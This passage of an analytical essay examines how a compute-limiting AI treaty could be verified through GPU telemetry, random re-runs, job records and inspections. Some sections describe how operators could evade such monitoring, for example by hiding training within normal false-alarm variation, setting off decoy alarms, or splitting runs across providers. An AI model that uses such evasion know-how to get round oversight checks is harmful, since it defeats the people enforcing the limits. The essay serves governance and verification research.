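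The verifier can then compare the answer with the operator's job records. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. Software could check whether a declared job started when the signal changed and ran on the GPUs that triggered the alarm. The IAEA already describes a system that matches operators' declarations with sensor data before an irreversible step, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. An honest operator's declaration can still differ from what the chips did. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because the software recomputes intermediate results to save memory. An operator could also use such a discrepancy to hide undeclared work.

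If the records leave doubt, the verifier can re-run a random sample of the declared work and compare the results. If 1% of the declared pieces are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false piece. Scher and Thiergart propose re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. They estimate that building one would take one to six years.

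The re-run can also fail to match for innocent reasons. Computers round numbers as they add, so adding them in a different order can give slightly different results. Some mixture-of-experts models also choose an expert for one user's text partly based on the other texts in the batch. Baker and colleagues expect that operators can remove these differences by recording random seeds, keeping batches together and using integer arithmetic. A match confirms that the declared work happened, but other work could have run beside it, so the verifier still has to check whether the declared jobs account for the chips' time.

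Inspection comes last because it exposes the most. Baker and colleagues propose first examining more chips and workloads at the suspicious site. The automated checks could then return more than a yes or no, and more people could read the operator's declarations, beginning with the operator's own employees. The verifier's staff would read code only after these steps. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch chips off during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those chips but could be very expensive. Scher and Thiergart leave open how much access inspectors should get after an alarm and how often they may investigate.

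### Hiding among the false alarms

An operator who knows the usual number of false alarms could limit its violations so that the alarms they cause stay within that number. Inspectors may also stop looking closely after following up hundreds of false alarms, and the operator could speed this up by deliberately setting off alarms with harmless activity.

If hidden training added five alarms an hour at the site with 66 false alarms an hour, nobody would notice, because the number of false alarms typically varies by about eight from hour to hour even if they are independent. Over a week, the training would add 840 alarms to about 11,000, while chance variation would be only about 105. Counting for longer therefore helps, provided the normal rate is stable. If new software or changing demand moves that rate by 10% from week to week, the change of about 1,100 alarms could hide the extra 840.

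A better reply is to investigate a random sample of alarms fully, however routine they look. Suppose inspectors choose one alarm in 100, and an investigation recognises real training only one time in ten. Hidden training that causes 3,600 alarms in a month would escape with a probability of:

(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)³⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

This requires about 500 full investigations a month at one site, more than 90% of them into innocent work. That is realistic only if automatic re-runs do most of the investigating or the false-alarm rate falls substantially. As with random checks, an operator with one cover story that always worked would pass every investigation.

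Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter an operator from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one. They also expect the cost of focused investigations to encourage operators to avoid alarms. Penalties and investigations would both hurt an honest operator whose permitted work resembles training, so the verifier needs to know how many alarms permitted work normally causes.

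### A public record of normal activity

Nobody has published false-alarm rates from a large working data centre. A proposed public observatory would help fill this gap. Publicly funded computing centres would publish telemetry from their GPUs, labelled as training, inference or non-AI work. Researchers could test detectors on this data, and the centres could later add network, power and electromagnetic measurements.

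According to the proposal, public projects that build open models have enough chips and can supply labels. Leading AI companies also have enough chips but probably won't share labels, and individual researchers who could supply labels don't have enough chips. The suggested starting point is Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, where the open language model Apertus was trained. The observatory would be patterned on Galmon, a network of volunteers' receivers that has monitored Europe's Galileo navigation satellites since an outage in 2019.

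The author raises several objections to the idea. Anyone can receive a satellite's signals, but GPU telemetry stays inside the data centre unless the operator chooses to record and release it, and the operator can forge it. A voluntary scheme would attract the operators nobody is worried about, and a company could join to look cooperative and then argue that stricter checks are unnecessary. The author replies that the observatory would give researchers a shared record of what real clusters do, even though it would not verify suspicious operators.

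These objections matter less for measuring false alarms, because false alarms come from honest work. Showing that false alarms are rare also takes many hours of data. If a monitor raises no alarms in T hours, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/T per hour, at 95% confidence, so Kimpson's half-hour of decode could not rule out six false alarms an hour. To show that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per GPU per month, a verifier needs about 2,200 GPU-hours without an alarm. Alps accumulates that many in 13 minutes, but the recordings would have to cover many different jobs and days, because false alarms tend to occur together on GPUs running the same job. At one false alarm per GPU per month, 10,000 GPUs would still raise about 14 an hour.

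A research cluster may also rarely serve many users at once, and Rahman and Tajdari's recordings include no such serving. A verifier would need recordings from a commercial inference provider to learn how often such a provider sets off false alarms.

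## What chip signals can say about AI research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much more efficient to train. The treaty includes both measures because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could match one that now takes 10²⁴.

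To enforce the research ban, a verifier would need to know an experiment's purpose and whether its method was new, but chip signals reveal only what kind of computation ran. Scher and colleagues plan to enforce the ban mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Most AI research uses chips at some point, though, so the signals could still help inspectors decide where to look.

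| Activity | What the chip shows | Tested method that could flag it | Permitted work that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretraining run | Regular training steps for weeks on many chips | NVML classifier; current probe (one GPU only); facility power tracker (simulated) | An approved run |
| Small experiment | Training steps for minutes or hours on a few chips | NVML classifier; current probe | Training a small medical model |
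| Fine-tuning | Training steps, with very short updates for LoRA | NVML classifier and current probe, both weaker against LoRA diluted with inference | Adapting a model for a customer |
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly decode, with bursts of training | None tested; the bursts should resemble fine-tuning | Serving users between fine-tuning jobs |
| Evaluation | Prefill and decode on a fixed set of questions | None, if the operator has declared similar inference | Answering customers' questions |
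| Synthetic data | Long, steady decode | None, if the operator has declared similar inference | Processing documents in bulk |
| Research agent | Prefill and decode, with pauses while other programs run | None | A customer's coding agent |

Small experiments matter because researchers usually try a new method on small models first. Sixteen H100s are the most that an owner could keep without monitoring under the draft treaty. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in about two hours, or 80 times in a week. Each run would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about a hundredth of the level at which the treaty starts to require approval. The treaty counts a large search over training settings as one training run, but a detector can't distinguish 80 trials of one idea from 80 unrelated models.

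Running evaluations and generating synthetic data both involve only inference, and their legal status could differ even if their signals were identical. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body exempt safety evaluations, while they list data generation among the methods used to create frontier models. Some of Kimpson's training runs included evaluations of the model, but the detection rates count only windows with a complete training step, so they are not evidence that a detector can recognise an evaluation.

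### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer updates the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the time. *APRIL* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up generation, reports that it takes more than 90% of total running time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that generating attempts took over 90% of each training step for a 30-billion-parameter model with up to 128,000 tokens of context.

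NVIDIA's *Accelerating RL Post-Training with Speculative Decoding in NeMo RL* simulates a 235-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs. In the best cases, faster generation alone made the whole process more than 2.2 times as fast. The other stages therefore took at most 1/2.2, or 45%, of the original time, so generation took at least 55%.

Generation can account for a much smaller share of the computation than of the time, because the chip spends much of decode waiting for memory. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so if the trainer uses every token once, generation accounts for only 25% of the operations. If the trainer uses only one attempt in eight, generation accounts for 16 of every 22 operations, or 73%.

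This difference matters for a limit on computation. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definitions do not specify whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the limit. Including them would raise the total by a third if the developer trained on every attempt, and multiply it by 3.7 if the developer trained on one in eight.

What a verifier sees also depends on where each phase runs. If the same chips run both phases, minutes of decode alternate with bursts of training. A continuous monitor could catch every burst, but a single random window would usually contain only inference. If separate chips generate the attempts, those chips look like an inference service, and only the other chips update the weights.

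Two features might still reveal the generating chips. They have to load new weights regularly (14 GB each time for a 7-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight), while a chip that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. They may also stop and start. Lamba, Berce and colleagues, in *RL Post-Training*, estimate that clusters are idle for 40% to 60% of the time because generation and training typically take turns. *APRIL* attributes some idle time to a few long answers that delay a whole batch. However, idle chips are expensive, so developers are working to eliminate the gaps. Some training systems already send part of the generation to chips that are also serving customers.

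None of the three main detector studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. Rahman and Tajdari's 446 ordinary training runs included 180 of supervised training, 224 of two kinds of multi-GPU training, and 42 of LoRA. The other two studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson, recorded full fine-tuning and LoRA. The closest evidence comes from training disguised by mixing in inference, which reinforcement learning does anyway. Both classifiers did worst on LoRA disguised this way. A developer who uses LoRA for reinforcement learning could produce a similar signal without trying to hide anything.

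### Research agents and discarded updates

An AI agent that designs experiments may use the same model and servers as one that fixes a customer's software. Both read long prompts, generate text and wait while other programs run. The difference is in the text, which the tested detectors do not read.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether an existing model is doing dangerous research is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. They considered the problem less urgent because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing AI research. Models have since become far more capable, so this is no longer a good reason to leave inference unexamined.

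An agent's work is easier to detect when the agent tests an idea by training a model, because the verifier could then recognise a small experiment, though not who or what designed it. Research that needs no training, such as writing a faster program for running models, would appear only as inference and ordinary computing.

Training that discards its updates causes the opposite problem, because it triggers Kimpson's signature check even though no model changes. Engineers might do this to test new servers, and researchers who study how models work sometimes run the backward pass to trace which inputs influenced an answer. The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, so this work might not count. The verifier could check whether the weights changed by comparing their cryptographic fingerprints from before and after the run, if it had a trustworthy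 way to obtain them.

### From "this is training" to "this run exceeds the limit"

Rahman and Tajdari consider whether a GPU is training a model to be the fundamental question for governance. At a site approved only for inference, it is, because any confirmed training breaks the rules. But the draft treaty permits a lot of training:

- Below 10²² operations, a training run needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
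- Above 10²⁴, the treaty bans it.
- For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

Suppose a classifier correctly reports that 1,000 H100s spent 20 days training, and that they ran at half their peak speed. Their work could fall into any of these categories:

| What the chips were doing | Operations | Status under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training one new model with 16-bit numbers | 8.5 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
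| Training one new model with 8-bit numbers | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Fine-tuning an existing model with 16-bit numbers | 8.5 × 10²³ | Banned |
| Training 100 unrelated new models with 16-bit numbers | 8.5 × 10²¹ each | Allowed without approval |
| Finishing a 16-bit run that had already used 5 × 10²³ operations elsewhere | 1.35 × 10²⁴ in total | Banned |

To choose between these rows, the verifier needs to know the number format, the starting weights, which chips belong to each job, and any earlier work on the same model. A power reading gives only a loose estimate of the number of operations. The verifier could assume that the chips ran at their full 8-bit speed, but this would clear the run only if it lasted less than six days, even if the verifier knew that the model was new.

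Some rules also depend on the training data. Rahman notes that the US executive order's reporting threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. No published detector is designed to distinguish biological sequences from other training data.

### Runs split across providers

A developer could also keep each part of a run below a reporting limit by dividing the run among several cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats a workload's type and the amount of computation it uses as separate properties that a provider can estimate. A provider can fairly easily spot a run spread over its own data centres, but combining data from several providers is much harder. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and a developer performs 3 × 10²⁵ with each of four providers. All four could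 correctly classify the work as training, and none would see a run above the limit.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to add up the pieces of a training run that has been split into smaller jobs. Each provider would compare a job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three would be classified as training, and one that exceeds only some as potential training. For a reporting limit of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest setting the first threshold at 10²⁴ operations so that smaller pieces of a run still exceed it.

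For each customer, another program then adds together jobs that ran one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total operations or the combined speed exceeds a limit, inspectors investigate. Besides classification, the method needs verified customer identities, operation counts, start and end times, records of data exchanged, and reports to other providers or a central body. Seferis and Fist say such reporting exists only in part.

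Rahman and Tajdari argue that this defence fails if customers can disguise training from their providers. But Seferis and Fist's version depends less on recognising training than this argument implies, because it flags large jobs even when their type is uncertain. Seferis and Fist reason that a disguise can only add activity, so it cannot bring a job below a threshold.

This approach would produce many false alarms. At their peak 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s serving customers would pass 10²⁴ operations in 12 days and count as potential training. The speed threshold causes a similar problem, because Seferis and Fist want it low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three years. That threshold is about 1,000 H100s at peak speed for a 10²⁶ limit, but only 11 for the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, so the treaty's limit would lead the rule to flag anyone who rented two eight-GPU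 servers.

A signal-based classifier could clear customers who only run inference, but it might also clear chips that generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the parts of a run can train while exchanging almost no data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise warns that new training methods could make split runs more common and harder to detect. Rahman cautions that even if a regulator finds one site, it may be unable to prove that the site belongs to a larger run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty, is more optimistic. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, it expects inspections to help link one site to the others.

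Detecting split runs therefore looks feasible when a few cooperative companies rent chips to customers they can identify. It is much less certain when a state owns the data centres, because the state would then be the customer, the provider and the record keeper.

### A tripwire for large runs

Distinguishing training from inference is still useful as an early warning. It takes few resources, reveals little about the model, and has worked best on multi-GPU training, which includes every large run. Scher and colleagues also make it the starting point for monitoring chips. If a site approved for inference appears to be training a model, inspectors have a clear reason to ask for an explanation, even if they don't know the size of the run.

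Cankaya argues in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* that broad workload categories are not enough to verify an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement might allow only approved models, or forbid certain uses of them. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. In that case, the workload is inference, the model is the declared one, and the number of operations can be normal.

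Cankaya's objection is decisive for rules of that kind, because a better classifier would only confirm that the chip was running inference. The objection matters less for a ban on all training at a particular site. A cap on the size of training runs falls in between, because the tripwire can show the verifier where to look, but the verifier needs other evidence to measure the run.

### What records and re-execution would add

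Scher and colleagues would require developers to submit their code, training data and expected number of operations before any run above 10²². A declaration of this kind turns the limit into simple arithmetic. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 7 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Inspectors could re-run a random sample of steps to check the size of the model, the number format and the data. Fingerprints of saved weights would show whether the run started from an older model, and whether one provider's job continued another's. The code would also reveal the training method, which inspectors could compare with the treaty's list of approved techniques. Inspectors would then use chip signals to check that the run used the declared chips at the declared times.

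Cankaya's design would extend such records to inference. Devices on the network cables would record the AI servers' traffic and give the verifier only fingerprints of it, while the operator kept the data. The verifier would later choose random records to be re-run in a sealed facility that reported only an agreed result. The aim is to tie every pass through a model to a particular time and piece of hardware. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The design is a working draft, and nobody has built the full system.

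Re-execution could still miss work that was never recorded. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference, checks on inference would slow training substantially only if verifiers did at least one of three things: accounted for more than 95% of a site's computation, erased the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-executed outputs so accurately that less than 0.01% of the traffic could carry hidden data. Power readings fall just short of the 95% standard even on favourable assumptions, since the lowest bound that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated still left 5.9% of a chip's capacity unexplained. According to the essay, re-execution and tests of what is in a chip's memory are probably workable on short notice.

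Even with a complete and accurate record of a research agent's work, somebody would have to judge whether the text it produced was forbidden research or ordinary programming. Re-execution could confirm that an approved model wrote the text, but it would not settle that question. The draft treaty has a special division define the boundary. Applying the definition would require a program inside the sealed facility to read a sample of users' conversations, which operators have much more reason to resist than a sensor on a power cable.
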